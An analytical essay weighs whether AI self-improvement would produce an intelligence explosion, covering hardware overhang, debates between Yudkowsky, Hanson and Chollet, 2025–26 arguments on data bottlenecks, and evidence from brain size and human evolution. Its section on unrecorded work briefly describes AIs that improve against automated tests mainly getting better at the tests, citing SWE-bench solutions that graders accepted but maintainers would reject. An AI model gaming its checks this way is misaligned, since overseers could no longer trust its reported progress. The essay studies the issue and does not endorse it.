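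The table also counts against "bottleneck or breakthrough". In its third row, the AI keeps improving indefinitely but doesn't explode, because each doubling takes longer than the last. The same thing happens if recalcitrance rises as the square root of intelligence, or as its square, so this outcome doesn't require recalcitrance to rise at one exact rate. Yudkowsky could reply that recalcitrance won't rise like that, but he would then be relying on the evidence from evolution, because the idea of reinvestment alone doesn't imply "bottleneck or breakthrough".

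Bostrom's equation is mainly a way to organise the argument, because there is no agreed scale of intelligence. On a different scale, the same history could give a different value for recalcitrance. More recent work tries to use measurable quantities. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses estimates of how much software improves in return for more research and how far software is from its limits.

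### What happens if the software comes late

Even if an AI never improved its own code, it could still arrive very suddenly if there were a large hardware overhang when someone wrote the software.

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) begins with an argument that Moravec and others had made in various versions. On this argument, computing power greater than a human brain's will become cheap within a few decades, and researchers will probably develop the software within two decades after that. Human-level AI would therefore probably exist before 2060.

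Critics of this argument usually attack its second step, since people could have a fast computer without knowing how to make it think. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises findings by Sandberg and Carl Shulman that better hardware helped AI in several areas, including chess and computer vision, but that better software often seemed to help more. It adds that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally dramatic gain in machine intelligence.

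Sandberg suggested that research may have to happen in sequence. Important inventions are rare, and researchers often can't plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last. Ten thousand people probably can't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten. If so, more money and chips would speed up the search for the software only a little, and hardware would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

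To see why the delay matters, suppose that running one human-level AI takes a computer costing $1 billion, the most any project can afford, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If the software is ready now, a project can run one AI today, two in two years, and four in four years. There may still be an intelligence explosion, but hardware limits its speed, at least at first.

If the software takes another 20 years, the price of computing halves ten times in the meantime. On the day the software is ready, the project can go from having no human-level AIs to running 1,024 of them for the same $1 billion, or a smaller number of much faster ones.

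Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual transition, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. He found it hard to see a coherent argument for a transition that is both late and smooth. The sharp transition worried him more, because few people would be prepared for sudden success after decades of disappointing results, and whoever got there first would be tempted to compromise on safety to keep the lead.

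Two of the assumptions here now look doubtful. One is that an early AI would need all the hardware its makers could afford just to run. Today's models take far more computation to train than to run. Suppose a company trains a model on chips that perform 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, and one copy of the finished model needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. When training ends, the same chips can run 100,000 copies. So even an AI built as soon as hardware allowed could run in large numbers from the start, and the early transition might not be very soft.

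The other doubtful assumption is that the software arrives all at once. If AI becomes useful gradually, companies will already be running weaker AIs on the available chips before the first human-level one exists. The new software would then replace a thousand researchers with a thousand slightly better ones, which is a much smaller jump than going from none to a thousand. Development up to 2026 looks more like this, since AI companies' models were doing a great deal of programming well before any of them could build a successor alone. There could still be a jump if one late improvement made a very large difference, for instance by letting the AIs work without human direction.

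### Objections from forecasting and from language models

People who think hardware is the bottleneck can estimate the date of an intelligence explosion by extending a price curve. Nobody has a similar curve for insights, so the design view seems to offer no forecast. Yudkowsky largely accepts this and counts the date among the things we probably can't know. But that doesn't make the hardware forecast right, because even a very regular curve can track an input that isn't the bottleneck.

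Yudkowsky offers a rough way to estimate the odds of an intelligence explosion. Researchers keep building systems that search more widely or more cleverly than any before them, and none has yet set one off. He applies Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of something that has never happened from the number of times it could have. After 18 failures, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in 20 chance of success, and the next 20 attempts about even odds of at least one success. The result depends heavily on what counts as an attempt, so it is more useful as an argument against complacency than for predicting a date.

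A more serious complaint is that "insight" can explain anything. The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes an insight as a piece of information that makes many other problems easier to solve. Sudden progress in AI can then be explained by an insight, and a lack of progress by an insight that nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky's 2013 account of how self-improvement might take off has the same flaw, because it's hard to think of a route it would rule out. Takeoff could begin with a basic breakthrough, with a mass of programs that modify themselves, or with someone who spends an unprecedented amount on computing power for algorithms that scale tolerably well.

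Yudkowsky saw the problem and proposed that each side write down how much improvement it expects from a given investment and which historical observations would prove that estimate wrong. His own report only begins that work. Still, the design view makes a testable prediction. If a good design is what AI lacks, adding hardware to an inadequate design should soon stop producing new abilities.

Large language models are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument on this point, since GPT-3 gained new abilities mainly by being larger than GPT-2. In 2002 he had called neural networks useful tools but no substitute for a complete mind. He expected programmers to design separate systems for the senses, concepts and deliberate thought, and make them work together. Instead, developers trained one fairly simple kind of network to predict text, and it learned to answer questions, write code and work through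 problems. He seems to have been wrong about how people would build capable AI, and "physics envy" turned out to be a better research strategy than he thought.

One reply is that a simple training method can produce a complicated mind, just as evolution, which is also a simple process, produced the brain. A trained network may contain many specialised, interdependent parts that no programmer designed. Yudkowsky could then be right about what intelligence is, but this gives little support to the claim that design is the bottleneck, because a large enough computer could find much of the design by itself.

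A better reply is that someone had to invent the method, and both the Transformer and the training of reasoning models were advances in design. The argument about reinvestment still holds too, because an AI that discovers a better way to train its successor has improved the system that will make later discoveries, even if no one understands how the successor works.

By 2026 there was also some evidence about "bottleneck or breakthrough". AI was already helping to improve AI, but Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the effect was too weak to sustain an acceleration. Yudkowsky expected this middle ground to be narrow. His prediction could still come true, since he allowed that an AI might make slow but significant progress there while moving steadily towards an explosion, and the feedback has been getting stronger. But several years of useful, partial self-improvement are easier to explain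 if design improvements get harder as they accumulate, or if they depend on something that the AI can't produce by rewriting its own code.

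## The case that knowledge, data and experience are the bottleneck

An AI may be unable to produce knowledge of the world by rewriting its own code. Some people think a mind is powerful mostly because of what it has learned, including skills and a feel for what deserves attention. More chips or a better learning method would help an AI absorb knowledge faster, but somebody still has to collect that knowledge, and a lot of it comes only from doing the work and seeing what happens. People who hold this view can still expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that a company could get an intelligence explosion from AIs kept in a datacentre with no new information from outside.

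### Hanson's case for content

Robin Hanson defended this view against Yudkowsky in 2008 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He drew on the experience of Douglas Lenat, who in the 1980s wrote EURISKO, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from EURISKO that researchers overrate architecture, the general design of a mind, and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. So Lenat built Cyc, a database of common-sense facts, hoping it would eventually know enough to read and ask questions for itself.

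Hanson used "content" to cover both facts, like the capital of France, and anything else in a mind that helps it focus its attention well. He thought people had accumulated this content in small pieces over a very long time, as better techniques and habits displaced worse ones. In *Shared AI Wins* (Hanson, 2008), he called it "pure fantasy" that the right mathematical architecture could reach human-level intelligence from raw data, since nobody could build a working cell or economy that way either.

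If Hanson is right, it's hard for a small team to take off alone. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. To raise that average much, a team must get better at thousands of different things, and other people hold most of the relevant content. The team can rediscover it all, which is slow, or trade for it, which helps its trading partners improve too. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson doubts that a small team with tiny resources would find one big innovation in AI architecture and quickly pull ahead.

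Hanson also distrusted Yudkowsky's mathematics of reinvestment. An equation with only two things that speed each other up, and no diminishing returns, can easily produce infinite growth. In a real economy, dozens of things affect one another, and the usual result is steady exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, which is different from knowing many things. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person, so a few programmers acting as teachers, and later a large supply of electronic text, would be enough. He also doubted that AIs could trade content, because two AIs with different designs would form their concepts of an apple in what amounts to two different languages. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many incompatible forms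 and then converge on a standard.

Language models are evidence against both of their views. They learned from raw text with a fairly general architecture, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. He had expected AIs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary writing. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* takes his position to imply that deep learning couldn't work at all. But the models also needed an enormous amount of text, written by millions of people, and they still learn far less from each example than people do. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

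Hanson also seems to have been right about trade. Companies often train one model on the written output of another, so text is the common language that Yudkowsky thought AIs would lack.

### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the deep-learning software Keras, published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

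Chollet starts from the claim that no intelligence is general. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never properly learn to speak. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance across all possible problems. If a mind works only with a particular body, upbringing and set of problems, improving the mind alone will achieve little, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt doesn't increase its output much.

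The theorem doesn't help him much. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial, because it concerns random problems and the real world has patterns. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, and repeats that sequence three more times. A rule that only counts heads and tails gives heads a chance of roughly a third on the next toss. A person notices the pattern and is nearly sure of heads. On a truly random sequence, the person has no advantage but loses very little. Walking on the Moon is one sign that people are more general than octopuses in this sense.

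Chollet has a stronger argument when he says that a mind needs experience, but Yudkowsky points out that needing some experience doesn't mean needing a lot. AlphaGo Zero learned Go in three days by playing against itself, without any human games, and surpassed human knowledge of the game. Go is an unusually easy case, though, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and the rules determine who won, so AlphaGo Zero needed only computation to practice. Yudkowsky asked why learning to reason or do science should be different, and the recent arguments about data are largely attempts to answer that question.

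Chollet also argues that brainpower isn't what holds people back. If it were, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional control over their circumstances, and mostly they don't. But human brains are too similar for this comparison to show what a much greater intelligence could do. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, and studying the cleverest chimpanzee would not have shown anyone what humans would achieve.

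Chollet's last argument uses science as an example of recursive self-improvement. He accepts that such self-improvement is real, but in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential* he says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion because "no system exists in isolation". Once one part improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Better science produces better tools for science, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he thinks physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950.

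Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, but he blames bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. He also says world GDP refutes Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially. GDP does refute it, but growth of a few per cent a year is not an explosion, and it's hard to say what would count as doubling our knowledge of physics.

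Even Yudkowsky, Chollet's leading critic, expects the scarcest input to prevent most of the gains from improving the others. He guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but their computers got no faster, progress might speed up only fiftyfold. If the computers got a thousand times faster instead, he guesses that progress would speed up at most fivefold. Chollet still doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

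### Losses in today's loop

Lambert's "lossy self-improvement" is a version of this argument for today's AI companies. He agrees that AI agents can do research on their own when the goal is a single number. Karpathy's autoresearch program, for example, lets agents run experiments to lower a model's loss. But people may not find a model with a lower loss any more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together, which requires tracking many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1–3% of performance. It's easy to make that last gain on one task while making the model worse at others.

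*State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, gives an example from his team's work on an open model called Tülu 3. The team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also made the model better at mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find, and an agent trying to raise one score would have had little reason to look for it. He expects companies that add more agents and compute to get more repetition along with the extra results.

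Lambert also borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. This evidence seems weak because patent counts don't measure how much each invention was worth.

In a long reply to Lambert's 2025 post, a reader defends *AI 2027*, the forecast Lambert was criticising, in which AI eventually speeds up AI research a hundredfold or more. The reader says the forecast already allows for messy research. In it, superhuman programmers speed up research only about fivefold, and without AI's help people would need roughly another five years to build AIs that can do the rest of a researcher's job. Those AIs would by definition be good at messy data work, so Lambert needs a reason beyond the messiness alone to think they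 will take much longer than that to build.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) asks why there is no explosion yet if AI is already helping to build AI. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If his measure works like Yudkowsky's *k*, then *k* is 0.1 to 0.2. A 100-point improvement from outside the loop would then produce a total gain of only 111 to 125 points.

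Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Much of the help from better AI may therefore go into preventing a slowdown rather than accelerating progress. The recent speedup that Epoch AI measured is some evidence against his view, but a single speedup falls far short of a runaway loop. Naam also says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

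Even if Naam's estimate is right, we can't infer from it what is scarce, because the loop would be equally weak whether companies were short of chips, good ideas or data.

### Work that nobody has recorded

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that data in particular is the bottleneck. He observes that models get good at what they can practise. Companies now provide much of that practice through reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks that a computer can score. Mechanize, which makes these environments, describes an engineer spending a week on each one to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed doubts that anyone will reach superintelligence by fixing failures one by one at that pace.

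He argues that for most jobs, the material for practice doesn't exist. Programmers leave behind the code itself, so a model that predicts code well is doing a programmer's work. Most other workers leave only descriptions of their work and advice about it. Learning to negotiate from books is like learning chess from the commentary without seeing the moves. Better sample efficiency, which means learning more from each example, doesn't help when there are no examples.

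AIs could simulate the work instead, but they would still need a way to tell whether they had done it well. Reed cites a finding about SWE-bench, a test in which models fix faults in real software. The software's maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that an automatic grader accepted. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. AIs that improved themselves against tests in a datacentre might seem to be approaching superintelligence while mainly getting better at the tests.

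Reed also makes a more speculative argument in the spirit of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody can simulate how customers will react to a product that doesn't exist yet, because the customers themselves don't know. On this view, AIs have to learn most work by doing it in the real economy, at its pace.

Even if all of this is true, it might not stop self-improvement. An AI doesn't have to be good at negotiating to invent a better learning algorithm, and an AI company has more records of AI research than of almost anything else. Reed's essay is mostly about whether self-improving AIs would quickly become good at everything.

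However, Reed extends the argument to AI research itself in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published in the newsletter Transformer. AI research includes choosing which questions to pursue, running huge computing clusters and manufacturing the chips, and much of what people know about this work is only in their heads. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating the job. He thinks it would take months to gather enough recordings to begin, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that delays like this could stretch the takeoff by several years.

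Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement learning environments for AI companies, told the newsletter that his work is short of human experts. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, his company needs people who are very good at such attacks, and the supply of these people is limited.

### How AI might make its own data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed reply. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software accelerates AI progress while the hardware stays fixed. Forethought thinks data shortages would slow that progress but not stop it from accelerating.

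Part of the reply is that better software, by definition, gets the same performance from less compute and data. An explosion driven by software therefore doesn't need an ever-growing supply of text. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments.

The AIs could also generate new data. A model can think about a problem for a long time, and its successor can then learn to produce the same answer quickly. For mathematics and code, the AIs could write many problems, attempt them all and keep only the answers that pass a check, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. AI research takes place inside the company, so the AIs could also see where they go wrong in real research and make practice material for it.

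Forethought's boldest suggestion is that AIs could make most of the data unnecessary by inventing a learning algorithm as efficient as a human's. Critics object that skills learned in a datacentre won't transfer to the outside world. Forethought replies that this confuses a trained network with the method used to train it. A network that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method worked for both games, and the Transformer, first used for text, also works for images and sound. If a thousand people recorded their work for four months, they would provide about 300 years of experience of a job, which might be plenty for an algorithm that efficient.

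Forethought concedes two slowdowns. The first is that companies have so far improved their data mainly by drawing on human experts and things humans have made. Once AIs are better than the experts, they will have to create better examples themselves, which is harder. Forethought calls the second a "paradigm tax". Today's models are so good at working with the Transformer because people have written millions of posts and programs about it. When an AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet, so the next generation of models may be worse at using it than at using the Transformer.

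Neither problem prevents acceleration if it slows every stage by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and a shortage of data makes each take 50% longer. They then take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still speeds up. But suppose the shortage doesn't delay the first improvement, doubles the time needed for the second and quadruples it for the third. Each then takes 12 months, and progress doesn't speed up.

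Forethought's argument is weakest here, because the handicap could well grow wherever results take a lot of computing or time to check. An AI can test in seconds whether a program runs, but it may need a large training run or months of use by customers to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing. As AIs take on more ambitious research, more of their answers may be this hard to check, and a wrong answer that looks right can end up in the next model's training data. Thinking for longer doesn't solve the problem if the AI can't tell which of its ideas were good.

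Reed raises the same difficulty about learning algorithms, since AIs can't choose the best one without realistic problems to try it on. Forethought suggests that they develop an algorithm on one set of digital tasks, then test it on very different ones and a few real ones. That should catch an algorithm that only works for code, but it wouldn't help much with skills that none of the tests measure properly.

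Forethought says it would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. But it accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because skills learned through reinforcement learning still seem to transfer poorly. The two sides are therefore closer than their titles suggest. Forethought accepts that progress to the seed level may be slow, as Reed expects, but it expects rapid progress after that, while Reed expects progress to remain slow.

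### Telling the positions apart

Models improved fastest at code and mathematics, where practice material is plentiful, which fits the view that data is the bottleneck. But companies also put the most effort into those areas, and someone who thinks the bottleneck is compute or design could say that other skills will follow.

A company could learn more by temporarily cutting off new outside data, including recordings, expert demonstrations and customer conversations, while giving its AIs either many more chips or the freedom to redesign their own training on the chips it has. If compute is the bottleneck, the extra chips should improve the models broadly, including at work that no computer can score, and if design is the bottleneck, the redesign should do so. If data is the bottleneck, both changes should raise test scores but improve little else until the company lets in new data. The company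 would have to judge the models by real use, such as how much of their code project maintainers accept.

The best evidence about the self-improvement loop would come from the first major training method that an AI invents and no human has written about. If the next generation of AIs can master and improve that method using only what AIs have written, the loop can supply its own knowledge. If they make progress only after human researchers have spent months working with the method and writing about it, then Hanson, though wrong about Cyc, was right that knowledge matters most.

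## What the size of the human brain shows

A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have built spacecraft. This comparison is weak evidence of what a bigger brain can do, because much besides size changed after the two lineages separated some six million years ago. People on every side of the argument about AI still use it, because human evolution is the only known case in which minds that couldn't do science developed into minds that could.

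Someone who thinks computing power is the bottleneck can argue that evolution mostly enlarged the brain that was already there. Six million years is a short time for new mental machinery to evolve, whereas enlarging an existing organ is easy. On this view, language and abstract thought followed once the brain passed a threshold in size, and GPT-3's gains over GPT-2 look like a similar effect of scale.

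Someone who thinks design is the bottleneck can argue that a factor of three is small. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, tripling the training compute lowers a language model's loss by only about 5%. If tripling the hardware usually achieves so little, changes in the brain's organisation must explain most of the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky adds that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging an early ancestor's brain had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner.

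That last argument assumes that apes could have eaten enough to support bigger brains. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that a shortage of energy keeps other great apes from having more neurons, and that human ancestors somehow escaped this limit. If so, hardware was scarce for apes because they couldn't eat enough to run more of it.

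### Counting neurons

An average man's brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, not the 100 billion that textbooks gave for decades without citing a count. The count comes from breaking brain tissue down into a uniform suspension and sampling the cells in it. A formula fitted to other primates predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of that weight, within the range of 79 to 95 billion that BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives for the human brains in the count. She therefore describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain. A chimpanzee has about 28 billion neurons, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, so humans have about three times as many neurons in a brain about three times as large.

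This supports the capacity reading, since the number of cells doesn't require any special human design. But the formula predicts only how many neurons there are, not how they connect, and Herculano-Houzel allows that changes in particular regions may matter. The best-known such change is an enlarged prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, but the evidence for it is weaker than people often suppose. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old estimate that this region makes up nearly 30% of the cortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. Herculano-Houzel writes that modern measurements have overturned the idea that it is unusually enlarged in humans.

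Her figures also give some reason to doubt the capacity reading. By the same rules, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, yet the difference between what gorillas and baboons can do is far smaller than the difference between gorillas and humans. She answers that neurons work in combination, so tripling their number may achieve more in a brain that is already large, and that there may be a threshold. Both explanations are possible, but her neuron counts don't test them.

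Comparisons with more distant animals show that brain weight is a bad measure of capacity:

| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara | 75 g | 1.6 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 3.7 billion | 1.1 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

In rodents, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so a brain with ten times the neurons weighs 35 times as much. In primates, it weighs only 11 times as much. A rodent brain with as many neurons as a human brain would weigh about 35 kg. So human ancestors could grow such large brains partly because earlier primates had evolved a layout that was worth scaling up. The advantage of that layout increases with brain size, much like the advantage of a scale-dependent algorithm.

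*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) found that the brain of one adult male elephant had three times as many neurons as a human's, although Herculano-Houzel had suspected in 2009 that elephants would have far fewer. But 97.5% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure best known for coordinating movement, and its cortex had only a third as many as a human's. The paper concluded that superior intelligence goes with the number of neurons in the cortex. This keeps the capacity reading consistent with the elephant result, but only by changing the measure after the result was known. However, the rodent pattern, which Herculano-Houzel had speculated that elephants follow, predicts 3 billion neurons for the cortex, and that is much closer to the actual count than its prediction of 23 billion for the whole brain.

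Even by the new measure, humans don't come first. Researchers have counted about 37 billion neurons in the cortex of the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, roughly twice the human number. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than their behavior suggests, since an animal without hands can't make tools or light a fire however well it thinks. But that would also mean that a lot of capacity isn't enough by itself.

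Evidence from birds points the other way. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which ravens and other members of the crow family controlled their impulses about as well as great apes. Crows and parrots have much more densely packed neurons than primates, so their brains have more capacity than their size suggests. Even so, a raven has only about 2 billion neurons, less than a tenth of a chimpanzee's total. One test of self-control is a narrow basis for comparing minds, but on that test the birds seem to make better use of each neuron, as we would expect on the quality reading.

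### Brain volume and test scores

On average, people with bigger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests, as we would expect if more brain means more intelligence. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 194 samples totalling more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Other reasonable ways of selecting and analysing the studies gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

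A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores. If you picked two people at random, the one with the bigger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

Nave and colleagues avoided combining unlike studies by using 13,608 adults from one source, UK Biobank, a large British health project. They fixed their analysis in advance and allowed for sex, age, height and ancestry. The correlation between brain volume and test scores was 0.19, and brain volume accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. The test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and correcting for its unreliability raises the correlation to as much as 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes a later analysis of 18,426 UK Biobank participants that found a correlation of 0.28.

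In Nave and colleagues' data, an extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain went with a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about 2 IQ points. If this relationship extended to chimpanzees, having 1,000 cubic centimetres less brain than a human, a reduction of roughly two-thirds, would lower the predicted score by 1.4 standard deviations, from 100 to 79. But people who score 79 can talk, follow a story and teach their children to cook, and no chimpanzee can do any of these things. The relationship among living people is therefore much too weak to explain the difference between the species. Either size has a far greater effect somewhere between a chimpanzee's brain and a human's, as the capacity reading requires, or something other than size made most of the difference. We can't determine which from test scores, because everyone who takes the tests is already above any such threshold.

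There are other reasons not to extend the line. Herculano-Houzel points out that brains may vary within a species for different reasons than between species. In her laboratory's preliminary data, rats with bigger brains didn't have more neurons. If the same is true of people, a bigger human brain doesn't necessarily have more processors. We also don't know whether the extra volume causes the higher scores, since better schooling or health might affect both.

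The scores count against the idea that differences in intelligence are mostly differences in hardware. Men have larger brains than women on average, but the sexes' scores in UK Biobank hardly differ, and Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of the brain may compensate. The location of the tissue may also matter. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* (Chou, Fiecas and colleagues, 2025) studied 11,289 people and found the strongest link with test scores in one part of the prefrontal cortex. Yudkowsky's favourite example is the mathematician John von Neumann, who did far more than twice the scientific work of an ordinary person, though his brain was nowhere near twice as large.

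### Language and culture

On a third reading, human brains changed just enough to make language and imitation work well, and the spacecraft came from accumulated knowledge rather than individual brainpower. No single person could build one, and a person who grew up alone would be unlikely to invent farming. If so, individual ability may have changed little. This fits the view that knowledge is the bottleneck, and it resembles Hanson's account of people accumulating useful mental content in small pieces.

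In a simple model, apes discover ten useful techniques in each generation and pass on a fixed share of everything they know to their children. If they pass on nothing, they never know more than ten techniques. If they pass on half, the total levels off at 20. At 90% it levels off at 100, and at 99% it reaches 1,000. Making the apes twice as inventive only doubles these numbers. So two equally inventive species could differ a hundredfold in how much they know, just because one is much better at learning from its parents.

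Chimpanzees do perform about as well as humans on some individual tests. Nave and colleagues cite research on memory for numerals as evidence that humans don't have superior working memory. But communication can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees gain so little from human teachers. Trainers have taught them signs, but nothing like human grammar. Yudkowsky, who sets out the cultural reading to answer it, argues that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if a machine could transfer skills directly between their brains. Something about individual human minds must have changed too. The effects of that change and of culture can't be cleanly separated, because an animal can't benefit much from culture it doesn't understand, and even a clever animal has to start from nothing without culture.

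If culture explains most of the human advantage over chimpanzees, the comparison gives us much less reason to expect that a bigger or better-designed AI would far surpass people. The big gain came from starting to accumulate knowledge, which a species can do only once. Language models already have much of that gain because they learn from the writing of millions of people.

Yudkowsky answers that humans may have barely begun, since they can't copy their knowledge the way an AI could. He also asks why the printing press seems to have brought such large gains of its own if language was the only threshold that mattered.

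The ape calculation partly supports him. Raising the copying rate from zero to 90% adds 90 techniques to the apes' stock, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds another 900. But the calculation assumes that ten more techniques are always within reach. If a company's AIs can discover very little without outside data or slow experiments, perfect copying will only spread those few discoveries more widely.

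### From human evolution to self-improving AI

Yudkowsky's main argument for large returns on intelligence concerns what evolution had to do to produce humans, rather than what humans achieved afterwards. By his estimate, brains grew only about fourfold between *Australopithecus*, an early ancestor with an ape-sized brain, and modern humans. This is evidence against the view, held by some pessimists, that each step up in intelligence requires many times more hardware than the last.

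Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use. Imagine a mutation that lets an early human do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection would tend to favor the lower energy use, and the brain would shrink. But our ancestors' brains grew. Yudkowsky infers that better design made additional brain tissue more useful, so that capacity and quality increased together, each making the other more valuable. This seems more plausible than explaining the growth by capacity alone or quality alone. But a richer diet could also explain it, because it would have made bigger brains easier to sustain, with or without a better design.

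He also notes that evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, we would expect the later stage to have taken far longer.

The weakness of this argument is that natural selection probably favoured intelligence more strongly as early humans came to compete more by their wits. In Bostrom's equation, that would mean optimisation power rose, so recalcitrance could have risen too. If selection for intelligence became ten times stronger but progress only doubled in speed, each improvement had become five times as hard.

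Yudkowsky agrees that selection probably intensified, but thinks this can explain the record only up to a point. A mutation that gives its carriers 3% more surviving offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the species. If it does spread, it takes around 875 generations in a population of half a million. Mutations with a much smaller benefit usually disappear. So if each improvement to the brain had become tiny, evolution would have nearly stopped.

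This calculation puts a lower limit on the gains in offspring, but not on the gains in intelligence. If the cleverest member of a group attracted most of the mates and allies, a very slight gain in intelligence could bring many more offspring. Evolution could then continue at full speed while intelligence became steadily harder to improve. Yudkowsky accepts that competition for mates might have had some effect of this kind, but he doubts that it was large enough to hide strongly diminishing returns. The fossil record doesn't settle the question, because it shows skull sizes and tools rather than how hard each mental improvement was.

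The argument also has to show that what held for evolution will hold for engineers. Yudkowsky expects engineers to find each stage no harder than evolution did, because they can plan several changes together. He also saw no reason why AI should become much harder to improve just beyond the human level. There is now a reason, because a language model that overtakes human experts runs out of better examples to copy. This may not be a serious obstacle, but evolution never faced it, so the smooth path from ape to human provides no evidence about it.

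Another reply is that the jump from ape to human was enormous, but nothing like it will happen again. In most fields, each doubling of resources yields roughly the same gain. In chess, for instance, doubling a computer's power adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Humans broke the pattern because their ape ancestors had superb vision, movement and social sense but hardly any ability to handle symbols. Gaining that ability made all the others far more useful. Computers have handled symbols well from the start, and researchers work on every promising ability at once, so on this view AI has no equally large gap to fill. And if one team did fill such a gap, others could copy the idea, whereas chimpanzees couldn't copy human genes.

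The point about copying is good, but it concerns whether one team would pull ahead, not how fast AI as a whole would improve. The claim that AI has no large gaps looks wrong in 2026, given Sutton's complaint that language models can't learn on the job. If that is the missing ability, adding it might make their other abilities much more useful, as symbols did for apes. Even the steady gain from each doubling of computing power depends on design. Some of the best Go programs of the 1990s gained nothing from a faster processor, because they relied on hand-written knowledge. Each doubling began to help only after programmers adopted a new search method around the late 2000s.

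### The lineage that succeeded

If human intelligence had not evolved, nobody would be here to ask how hard that was. Intelligence might arise on only one planet in a trillion, and the inhabitants of that planet would still find that every step toward it had succeeded.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a crowd of lockpickers who each have five hours to open five locks. Some of the locks take ten hours on average and others a hundred, so only a very lucky few open all five in time. Among those few, the hundred-hour locks took about as long as the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent longer on them failed. We therefore can't tell from the record of a success how unlikely each step was.

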